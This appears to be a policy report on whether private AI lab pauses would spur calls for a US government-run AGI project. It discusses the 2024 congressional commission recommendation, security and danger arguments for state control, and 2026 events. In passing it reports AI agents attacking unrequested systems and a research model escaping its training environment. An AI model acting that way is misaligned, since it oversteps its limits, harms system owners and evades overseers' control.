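# Whether a private AI pause would hasten calls for a government-run AGI project

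## What the question asks: private pauses and the forms a government project could take

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system about as good as or better than people at all or nearly all mental work. In the United States, private companies are trying to build it. The leading ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers because they train the most capable AI models of their time. The federal government buys their models, tests some of them and has at times restricted them, but it does not run the training. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that this is unusual, since the state was involved in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications from early on.

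Some frontier developers are willing to pause for a while when they doubt that their own models are safe. This report calls such a company a "cautious developer", which describes its conduct without judging it. The worry is that officials in Washington might decide the country could not accept the resulting gap, and fund or run their own race to AGI without the company that had paused. The idea of a state race predates all of the pauses. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, so the question is what a pause would add.

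In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to rename AI "Super Intelligence" (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). In government documents since then, the phrase means AI in general, not AGI.

### What counts as a private pause

A private pause is a company's own decision, without a government order, to temporarily stop training or releasing its strongest models. Government restrictions can look the same from outside but are not private pauses. In June 2026, for example, the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's strongest model, over a suspected way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the episode as a first test of who decides on releases. Anthropic had not chosen to withdraw the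 model, so any reaction to the restriction is evidence about government orders rather than private pauses.

The length of a pause matters mainly relative to the gaps between companies. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). By that measure, a two-week pause would barely change a company's position. A company that paused for many months would probably drop out of the leading group, and officials who wanted the strongest American model would have to get it from someone else.

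The number of companies that pause affects how many strong American suppliers those officials could still turn to. If one company stops, the others carry on, and the replaceability argument (the claim that rivals then do the same work, so the pause only gives up the company's place) applies fully. If several leading companies stop together, few strong suppliers are still moving, which seems more likely to trigger a state project, but a joint pause may also depend on government support. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, separates steps that one company can take alone, such as giving outside evaluators employee-like access, from industry-wide limits on the rate of progress, and warns that some of that coordination is legally difficult and will need government support. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk antitrust trouble. A joint pause would therefore probably need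 Washington's approval beforehand, and a government that had just approved a pause seems unlikely to race ahead during it.

The effect of a pause on the government also depends on what the company stops doing. A company can hold back a release and keep training. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skill, which it gave only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. According to The Cairo Review, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos anyway, so a pause on release need not deprive the government of anything. A company can also stop training and keep selling its existing models. The government then keeps its current tools and loses only future ones.

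A company can also halt one stage of training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) came out on August 18, though smaller training runs went ahead. A second halt came after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). That halt ended on October 1, according to the dates in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

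All of these were short, partial and the work of single companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed of OpenAI and Anthropic in August that "neither is stopping". The industry's term is "pacing", which Amodei defines as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, and expressly not as halting training. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) goes further and calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. So no company has yet tried a pause long enough to seriously test the worry, and no group of companies has tried a joint one. The events of 2026 are only indirect evidence about those cases.

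### A ladder of state involvement

People who want Washington to "take over AI" can mean very different things, ranging roughly from the least state control to the most. Arrangements that bind nobody fall below the low end of this range. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, on internal controls, audits and board oversight, is voluntary. The online essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes an even less formal scene, in which a couple of officials visit each leading company, ask to follow its progress, and say they hope the matter never has to become official.

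1. Rules and licenses. The state sets conditions and the companies do everything else. Drug approval is the plain example: a manufacturer cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration agrees. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, offers it as a precedent for licensing AI development. American AI policy has mostly stayed lower than that. President Biden's 2023 order made companies notify the government of training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations and hand over the results of safety tests, until Trump revoked it in January 2025.

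2. Contracts and priority orders. The government pays for work, or moves its own orders to the front of the queue, and the company stays in charge. When public money or priority orders speed up private AI companies in this way, the result is a state-funded race. The main legal tool is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defense orders first and steer private production. The government redirected medical supply chains during the Covid pandemic, an example that jhallard gives in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*.

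3. Public ownership of shares. The state buys or receives part of a company. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 Trump showed interest in similar stakes in leading AI companies. A passive shareholder collects a share of the profits and does not choose which models to train.

4. A public-private consortium. Officials and companies run something together, and each side keeps its own organization. In the First World War the War Industries Board brought officials and businessmen together to coordinate American production.

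5. A government-run project. The state itself directs the training of frontier models, in its own laboratories or in companies it has taken over. The Manhattan Project is the example everybody reaches for. The army ran it, although private contractors such as DuPont built and operated much of the plant, so what marks this rung is who gives the orders and not who employs the engineers.

6. Nationalization with private rivals forbidden. The state takes ownership or control of the private companies, and nobody else may do the work. American nuclear policy just after the war came close: under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 a new federal commission owned the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that produced it.

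Real policies do not always fit on one of these rungs. The government can hold shares passively, but in 2008 it also chose directors and executives for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which amounts to control. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities, as well as issue priority orders. A state project might therefore take up so much of the country's computing power that no private company could train a frontier model. The effect would be close to the top rung, even though no company would change hands. It is disputed whether the Act allows this without Congress or the courts.

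*Soft Nationalization* predicts that Washington will combine several lesser measures, as national security seems to demand, and take ownership only as a last resort, partly because the parent companies are each worth more than a trillion dollars and their AI laboratories are tightly integrated with the rest of the business. The Cairo Review article predicts a similar progression. The government first gains visibility into what the companies are doing, then a say over particular training runs and releases. Classified work and secure facilities come next, and seizure becomes a serious option only if these steps prove inadequate or after a crisis. The article lists four possible triggers for seizure: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. It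 does not list a company's decision to pause. The closest case it discusses is a company refusing the military certain uses of its models, as Anthropic did early in 2026.

People use the word "nationalization" for anything from a government equity stake to outright ownership. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes "soft" nationalization. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) uses the same word in a dispute over federal ownership stakes. A minority or passive stake is better called public ownership. Counting every use of "nationalize" in 2026 as a call for a government-run AGI project would greatly overstate the number of such calls.

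### Calls, projects and races

Whether a pause would hasten a government project is really three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a pause would lead to more calls for a project, which can be answered from speeches, articles, bills and official recommendations. The second is whether a pause would lead to an actual project, for which the evidence is budgets, legal authority, computing power and staff. The third is whether that project would race ahead without the cautious developers.

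Calls for a government project are easy to make and don't always lead to one. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which The Cairo Review reads as a sign of contingency planning, not an immediate policy plan. Two years after the commission's recommendation, companies still do the frontier training. A government project also does not have to be a race. The design in Hastings-Woodhouse includes danger thresholds past which work must stop and a board with the legal power to refuse new training runs. A project might also hire, contract with or absorb the company that had paused.

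The full worry is that a private pause would bring louder calls for a government project, that those calls would lead to one, and that the project would race without the cautious developers. If, purely to illustrate the arithmetic, each step had even odds given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

A pause hastens a government-run project if it makes the project come sooner, or makes it more likely, than without the pause. If the chance of such a project by 2030 were 20 percent without a pause and 25 percent with one, the pause would account for only five of those 25 percentage points. A pause would also hasten a project that was certain either way if it moved the project from 2030 to 2028.

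Calls for a government project fail this test if they came before the halts, or if they came afterward for an unrelated reason. Thierer was already arguing against proposals from progressives, populists, national security hawks and AI companies themselves in an article for the R Street Institute on June 8, 2026, ten weeks before OpenAI announced its first halt. The dispute in Techdirt, from July 9, also came before the halt. Ackerman (2026) published *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* on October 30, after both of OpenAI's halts, but the stated reason is that oligarchs cannot be left holding a weapon of mass destruction, which would apply even if OpenAI had kept training all summer.

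Timing is also weak evidence because the events that lead a company to pause frighten other people too. In August, OpenAI gave two developments as its reasons for pausing, and one was an incident in which a swarm of its AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. An incident like that pushes people toward state control whether or not the company then stops training, so a rise in calls after the pause could come entirely from the incident. Anthropic's six-week delay is a cleaner case because, by Amodei's account, no security incident caused it, but the public learned of it only on November 30, 2026. Without a clean case, the best evidence is someone calling for a government project and giving the pause itself as the reason.

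Predictions of what a pause would do fall into three groups. Some people expect a state race, similar to the "US National Project" in Barnett and Scher (2025), *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, in which the government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide. Others expect a safety takeover, in which officials share the pausing company's alarm and use state control to reduce the field to fewer, more patient developers. A third group expects no government project, because rival firms continue the work or Washington regulates instead.

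## The 2024 recommendation for a Manhattan Project-style AGI program

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which called for a Manhattan Project-like AGI program in 2024, has no power to start one. Congress created the commission in October 2000, around the time of its debate over China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members, who usually hold six hearings a year and then send Congress a report of about 800 pages with nonbinding recommendations.

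Mike Kuiken, a commissioner who used to advise Senator Chuck Schumer on national security, discussed the commission's role in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview about the 2025 edition. He said congressional staff spend their days on "the alligators closest to the boat", while the commission looks further ahead. Some of its ideas become bills, such as the BIOSECURE Act, which targets Chinese biotechnology companies. A recommendation from the commission is therefore a serious official call for action, but it doesn't commit the government to act.

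### What the commissioners asked for

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, published on November 19, 2024, makes 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners marked as the most important. The first of the ten asks Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Its wording is firmer than that of several of the other nine, which only ask Congress to "consider legislation". All twelve commissioners approved the report, but they voted on it as a whole, so the vote does not show how many of them cared much about AGI.

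The recommendation's definition of AGI sets two different standards. The first is that systems be "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, which a system could meet by matching an ordinary person. The second is that they surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A program that pays for results would have to choose between these standards, because AI could meet the first years before the second.

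The recommendation lists two actions. The first is to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Federal agencies mostly get their money one year at a time. Multiyear authority lets an agency commit to buying for several years, which matters to a company deciding whether to build a data center that will take that long to pay for itself.

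The second action is to have the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". American defense orders can carry one of two priority ratings, DO or DX. A supplier must fill a DO order before its commercial orders, and a DX order before everything else. The Pentagon gave the DX rating to mine-resistant vehicles in 2007, when it urgently needed them in Iraq. A chipmaker with a DX order from the AGI program would have to fill it before orders from its cloud customers and from most weapons programs. The commissioners did not define the "ecosystem", which could plausibly include memory chips, servers and power equipment.

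The recommendation describes a government-funded race in which companies keep control of the work. Neither of its proposed actions would put an official in charge of a training run. The text includes no federal laboratory, director, transfer of ownership or ban on private rivals, and it doesn't specify a sum of money. The comparison with the Manhattan Project seems to be about urgency and priority rather than government control, since the Army ran the original.

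The commissioners do ask for state ownership when they want it. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes a factory for military drones that the government would own and a contractor would operate. The AGI recommendation has no such language. But the two actions are only "among" those the commissioners recommended, and "Manhattan Project-like" is loose enough that Congress could have founded a federal AGI laboratory and claimed to be following the advice.

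The commissioners proposed the program because of rivalry with China. The recommendation never mentions China, but the commission's whole mandate concerns China, and the commissioners wrote of "U.S. AGI leadership" as the goal. They did not discuss companies that are reluctant to build AGI, and treated the leading developers as willing suppliers who need longer contracts and higher priority for hardware. They made the recommendation 21 months before OpenAI announced its first halt, so a bipartisan official body was ready to call for a race without a pause to prompt it.

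### Where a paused company would stand

The commissioners' wording would not disqualify a company for pausing. The money is for "leading" companies, and a developer that stops for two weeks, as OpenAI did in August 2026, is still a leading company when it resumes. A developer that holds back a release but keeps training could also do the work, perhaps more easily, since the government might not want the models sold to the public.

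A long halt in training is different because the contracts are supposed to keep the work moving at a "pace and scale" that secures American leadership in AGI, and a company that isn't training can't keep up that pace. If it stopped before the contracts were awarded, officials would probably buy from its rivals. If it stopped partway through a contract, the outcome would depend on the terms. A cautious developer could try to negotiate a right to stop when safety tests go badly, with payments that continue while it investigates. Multiyear federal money might then make a pause easier to afford. But officials with three or four other suppliers would have little reason to agree to those terms, and the recommendation includes no safety conditions that would push them to.

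The DX rating would require suppliers to fill the program's orders first, so a developer without a rated order would wait longer for chips and power equipment. A company that had planned to pause for six weeks might be unable to restart at its old scale.

Federal money matters less than it might seem because the companies already spend so much. *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the commission by Ngor Luong (2026), cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI capital in 2025 and would invest more than $400 billion in 2026. Federal contracts would have to run to tens of billions of dollars a year to change the pace of development much, though priority for scarce hardware might change it sooner.

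The commissioners' plan works only while at least one leading company is willing to train. If all of them stopped together, its multiyear contracts and priority ratings would have no leading company to speed up. Officials who still wanted AGI would then have to pay weaker companies to catch up, force the leaders to continue, or run the training themselves. The 2024 proposal could at most be read to include the first of these.

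### The evidence for a Chinese race

On the day the report was published, Jacob Helberg, one of the twelve commissioners and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about AI and geopolitics, published a critique the same day that called the evidence "threadbare". He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

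Lovely then turned to China's 2017 AI plan, which sets a goal of leading the world by 2030. The plan looks like ordinary industrial policy, because it measures success by the size of the industry and its target of 1 trillion yuan is not far above commercial market forecasts. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviets turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens.

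The critique also listed technical mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the section behind the top recommendation, which is a fair reason to give it less weight, though they are not evidence about China's intentions.

A decent reply to Lovely's main argument is that a government that had decided to race for AGI might not announce it, and that a public plan from 2017 is poor evidence of private intentions in 2024. But this reply leaves the commission without evidence in either direction, and Helberg had stated the race as a fact. The commission also receives classified briefings, so some members may have known more than they could print, though nothing in the 2024 AGI recommendation hints at this.

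Leland Miller, another commissioner, defended the commission's methods in general a year later, in the same ChinaTalk interview as Kuiken. He said that staff researchers often push back when a commissioner's claim lacks evidence, and that the finished report is "evidence-based". Miller was not responding to Lovely, and the AGI recommendation is hard to reconcile with his description.

The commission's own staff have since cast doubt on the claim that China is racing toward AGI. In March 2026 Luong repeated the 2024 definition of AGI and compared it with China's term. Chinese documents use a phrase often translated as "artificial general intelligence", but it refers to broadly capable AI and does not imply a comparison with human minds. An English reader could easily mistake a policy on general-purpose AI for a plan to build AGI. Luong describes a strategy of spreading cheap, openly published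 models through factories, logistics and robotics, in which leadership comes from wide adoption rather than one breakthrough model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes a similar point in its headline and cites two causes, constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy focus.

Luong leaves open whether China prefers its strategy or has merely adapted to American export controls. Chinese companies might well race for AGI if they had the chips. Luong compares the training compute of the largest American and Chinese models of 2025. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used about 1.5 × 10^25, roughly one thirty-third as much.

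In the debate over a private pause, China's intentions may matter less than how many months its models trail American ones. An official deciding whether a pause is too risky will want to know the size of that gap, and may not care whether Beijing's policy documents mention AGI. Luong found that Chinese models had narrowed the gap dramatically during 2025, which strengthens the hawks' case. Helberg's claim about a race to AGI was unsupported in 2024, but a claim that Chinese companies are close enough to take advantage of a long American halt would now have good support.

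### What became of the proposal

Congress did not create the program, but it has acted in line with another of the commission's ten key recommendations from 2024. The second was to end the customs exemption for packages worth less than $800. By the end of August 2025, President Trump had suspended the exemption for all countries, and Congress had voted to repeal it from 2027. Many others had also wanted to end the exemption, so the commission was not solely responsible for the change.

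Congress did much less on AGI. The tax and spending law of July 2025 gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare its scientific data for AI and to begin work on self-improving models for science and engineering. The four technology companies in Luong's comparison invested more than 2,000 times as much that year. The annual defense law passed in December 2025 mentions AGI only in a provision requiring the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI. Neither law provided the large appropriation that a Manhattan Project-style program would need.

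Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, as a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order puts the Energy Department, whose laboratories grew out of the original project, in charge. The order requires the department to combine its supercomputers and scientific datasets into a single platform, train scientific models on it and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

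The Genesis Mission and the 2024 proposal have almost opposite designs. The commissioners wanted AGI and would have left the work to companies, while Genesis gives a federal department a direct role in training models for scientific discovery. The executive order behind Genesis does not set AGI as a goal, and it cannot appropriate money. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the order does not make a partner's participation depend on how fast it trains frontier models. Genesis is an actual project with a Manhattan Project label, but it is not the race that people who worry about pauses have in mind. It is better seen as a possible starting point for a state project, since it gives federal staff experience with models, data and shared computing.

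The commission had turned to other priorities before Genesis existed. Its members finished the USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) on October 10, more than six weeks before Trump's order, and again approved it unanimously. By then Helberg had left the commission and become an under secretary of state. In the chapter on manufacturing and innovation, where an AGI program would naturally have appeared, the USCC instead recommended a stronger biotechnology industry, tighter control of advanced chips, a fund for domestic industry and a national goal called "Quantum First" by 2030. Under the chip proposal, Chinese customers would rent chips through the cloud instead of buying them, so that American officials could see who was using the hardware and cut them off.

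Much of the commission's language about racing China shifted to its quantum goal. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with that goal. The commissioners asked for "significant funding" and a new institute for quantum software, and warned that whoever moved first might gain a lasting advantage. They wrote that the commission "presumes" China is racing to build a quantum computer that can break codes, and is probably hiding its best work. This wording is more careful than Helberg's in 2024 because it presents the claim as an assumption.

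Recommendation 8 in the 2025 list is classified. The public text describes it only as relating to "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", so it could concern AI or even be a version of the AGI program. Even if it is, a secret recommendation cannot do much to rally public support for a state-run race to AGI.

The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* appeared on November 18, 2026, three months after OpenAI's first halt. It is the commission's first report since the pauses, so it is a useful test of whether they hastened calls for a government-run AGI project. Randall Schriver, the chair, and Kuiken, the vice chair, were among the members who led the work, and both were commissioners when all twelve approved the 2024 report. One chapter covers China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI production "from wafer to weights".

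Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, reports 30 recommendations, ten of them key. None of the AI proposals it describes is an AGI program. One would require independent security checks and time-limited permits before Chinese open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) could be used for critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data. Another is an "American Data Initiative" to coordinate federal data management.

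A third proposal comes closest to the old DX rating. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales do not crowd out American demand for leading-edge wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. This would give American AI priority for scarce parts. But it would help every American buyer, including one that had paused, whereas a DX rating would favor companies with federal orders.

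This is some evidence against the idea that pauses lead to calls for a state race. The commission had already made such a call and had a new reason to repeat it, but apparently used its AI recommendations for other things. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 2024 and 2025 reports covered events only up to about October 10. If the 2026 report closed at a similar date, the commissioners had under two months to react to OpenAI's first halt and hardly any time to react to the second, which ended on October 1, and Anthropic's delay was not yet public. The commission also does not need to repeat a recommendation for it to stand, so omitting it is not a retraction.

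### The House committees' American alternative

Two days after the commission's report, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese AI models. Their investigation began in April 2026, before either of OpenAI's halts, according to a press release about the findings (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The report's three main cases are companies that had used Chinese open-weight models: the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

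The investigators found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at that price. The first group of recommendations in the report, on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, is headed "Build the American Alternative". An earlier, related bill from September would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

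This is a call for more American AI, but its goal is a model that a delivery company can afford, which is a long way from AGI. Price matters more than scale, and success means more businesses switching. Washington could pursue this goal by supporting companies that already publish their models, without running anything itself. If a later Congress does spend heavily on American models, this seems a more likely purpose than the AGI goal the commissioners proposed in 2024.

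It would also pass over some cautious developers, for a reason mostly unrelated to pauses. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and the chairmen themselves say people can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. A company that restricts its strongest models for safety, as Anthropic did with Mythos, would be an odd choice to supply them as free downloads.

The chairmen mention that act of restraint in their foreword. They write that in September 2026 an American developer found the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu about as good at building complete cyberattack tools as the Mythos preview, which its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They use the comparison to show how fast China is catching up, without blaming the company for holding back. A less friendly reader could argue from the same five months that holding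 back is pointless, and a cautious developer could answer that five months is a useful head start for the people who repair software.

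## Published arguments for government control of AGI development

The commissioners wanted a faster race and would have left the companies in charge of it. Other writers have argued that the state should take charge, mainly because of foreign spies, the danger of the technology, the commercial race at home, and the wealth that AI will produce. A pause would affect each argument differently. A company that stopped training because it feared its own model would worry a defense official and give a socialist columnist useful evidence, but the two would want quite different things done.

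### Foreign spies and the chain of command

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the security argument its best-known form in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The chapter is about superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, which Aschenbrenner expects soon after AGI. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Superintelligence will settle the military balance, and a lead of a few months could be decisive in a war.
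2. Hostile states, China above all, will try to steal it and to build their own.
3. No private company can protect it from a foreign intelligence service that makes the theft its top priority.
4. Only an elected government, with its courts, laws and chain of command, should hold military power on that scale.
5. So the state will take charge once officials understand what the companies are building.

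Aschenbrenner calls the main claim "not normative, but descriptive", though he also argues in the chapter that a state project is the only sane option. He predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. As of December 2026, there is still time for such a project, but he also expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and it has passed nothing close to that amount.

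The project in the chapter is less governmental than its name suggests, falling somewhere between a consortium and a government-run project. Aschenbrenner compares it to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. He imagines a joint venture in which the leading AI companies "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his) and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The project seems to have room for a company that had paused, since he wants to bring the best scientists together and use every available chip. The forecast therefore gives little support to the fear that a state race would leave out cautious developers.

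Later advocates have relied on the third premise. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on a year of research into how such a project might work, says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. It also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. That warning matters because the argument depends on the state keeping secrets much better than the companies do, which the companies' poor security doesn't establish.

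*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts most of the premises of the argument for a state takeover, including that the planned investment will be enough to reach AGI and that AGI's capabilities will be essential to military competition, but denies that a takeover follows. One of Aschenbrenner's own examples supports this objection. The B-29 bomber cost more than the Manhattan Project, yet Boeing, which built it, remained a private company. If military importance were the only reason for government involvement, large contracts would be enough, which is more or less what the commission recommended, so the case for going further rests on concerns about theft and command.

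The command premise gets its force from a comparison with nuclear weapons, which Rebecca Gibbons, who writes on nuclear policy, thinks is misdirecting AI policy. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), she accepts one part of the comparison, that leaving enormous decisions to single individuals is dangerous. But in the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with this, and members of Congress have introduced legislation to limit it. Giving the state control of superintelligence on the nuclear model would therefore move the decision from one person to another, although the second would be elected.

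Aschenbrenner answers that the military could already seize power if it wanted to, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have held it back for a very long time, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". His point about the companies' record is fair, but his argument is less reassuring about a new, secret project with few people in it, because fewer officers would be in a position to refuse.

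The events that Aschenbrenner expects to set the project off include frightening demonstrations, such as an AI that hacks critical systems by itself, and the discovery of Chinese spies in the companies. He does not include a company's decision to pause, but his chapter describes a very similar decision. The people in charge see ambiguous safety results and wonder whether to delay the next training run by three months, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner wants a government chain of command to make that call, whereas in a private pause a chief executive makes it without the intelligence reports. *Against Aschenbrenner*, another critique on the same forum, argues that he does not adequately consider a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation.

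A private pause strengthens the security argument for government control only while foreign rivals keep training. If Chinese developers had also stopped, a three-month delay would not reduce the American lead, and few people in Washington would care who had ordered it. If they were still training, each month of the pause would reduce it.

Amodei told Good Morning America in 2026 that a pause would work only if all the relevant players agreed to it, "including geopolitical adversaries", and if others could verify it. He thought people should at least try, but added, "I don't trust China at all." No such agreement exists, so adversaries would keep going during a private pause today, and a long one would strengthen the case for state control on security grounds.

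A pause would make the theft of a model more damaging. If a company keeps training, a stolen copy of its best model will be outdated within months, but one stolen at the start of a long pause would remain as good as anything the company has. However, the company could use the pause to improve its defenses, which would weaken the premise that private companies can't protect their work.

Even officials who accept the security argument may be slow to act on it. Aschenbrenner recounts that after Albert Einstein's letter warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, the government set up a committee and gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, by which time scientists had been warning about the bomb for more than two years and Europe was at war. If a pause influences Washington mainly as a warning from insiders, this history is a reason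 to expect a long delay between the warning and any project.

### The danger of private ownership

The security argument is about who might steal AI, but Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist on the left, is more worried about the people who already own it. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), which expanded on his October column three days later, he argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction by its makers' own estimates, that the people who control it cannot be trusted with it, and that the public cannot see inside the companies to check. Ackerman calls this a question of sovereignty and concludes that the government should use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without paying for them.

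Ackerman's evidence for the danger comes almost entirely from people who have worked on the technology. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ackerman argues that the owners cannot be trusted, citing the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023 for not being consistently candid.

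Ackerman also cites a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release in advance does not make smaller harms legal.

Ackerman's argument has a tension that he partly acknowledges. He distrusts the executives enough to wonder whether the apocalyptic forecasts are meant to raise share prices, and he can't tell whether the companies are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud. If it is fraud, the government would have no weapon to seize and could only prosecute.

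A private pause would do much to settle this question. A company risks little by publishing frightening forecasts, which may even impress investors, but a long halt in training would make it lose time, customers and its competitive position. A company that accepts those losses probably believes what it says about the danger. Its pause would in effect confirm Ackerman's first premise and, unlike the security argument, Ackerman's argument would become stronger whatever China does.

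The same pause would weaken the premise about trust, at least for the company that paused. Ackerman praises Coxon for having the moral rigor to stop and condemns Hubinger for continuing work that might end in extinction. By that standard, a company that paused would look fairly good, and his case for seizure would apply most strongly to rivals that kept going. The resulting call for state control would be a call to restrain the industry, since a 10 percent chance of extinction would be an odd reason for the government to go faster.

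Thierer's June article for the R Street Institute opposes every form of state ownership, but it contains some evidence that a private pause has already hastened calls for government control. He describes one wave of calls for strict control, including nationalization, after ChatGPT appeared, and a second after Anthropic warned that Mythos was too powerful for immediate public release. Both waves came before OpenAI's halts, but the second followed a private pause, Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos.

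Still, the order of events doesn't prove much. Mythos's capabilities were alarming in themselves and might have prompted calls for state control even if Anthropic had released the model. People were also already discussing nationalization in March 2026, the month before Anthropic announced Mythos, because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* (2026) quotes Palantir's chief executive, who predicted that Silicon Valley would bring nationalization on itself if it took everyone's white-collar jobs and also refused the military. A pause would fit only part of that prediction, because a defense official might well see it as another refusal, but it would also slow the loss of jobs.

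Gibbons gives a reason to doubt that seizing the companies would deal with the danger. A nuclear weapon kills when someone launches it, whereas the harm from an AI model mostly comes after its release, when other people use it maliciously. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of public release. If most of the danger comes from release, a rule about releases could control much of the risk while the companies stayed private. This argument is weaker against the concern that a model might do harm by itself before anyone releases it, which is closer to what Hubinger fears. In September, a research model's escape led to OpenAI's second halt.

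Gibbons also argues that the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A pause would provide some of both, so someone who accepts her argument could welcome a pause without wanting a government-run project.

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who has advised Trump on AI, rejects the premise of danger. In September he told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" and that developers are responsible for making their technology safe. On that view, a company that pauses to fix a safety problem is just doing its job, and officials have no reason to step in. If Sacks's opinion influences the White House, the danger argument is unlikely to succeed there under this administration, however many companies pause.

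### What Altman and Amodei have said

The heads of the two companies that slowed down in 2026 have both expressed some sympathy for a government role. Altman did so first, in March, five months before OpenAI announced its first halt. He said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot, and he speculated about the government nationalizing the companies.

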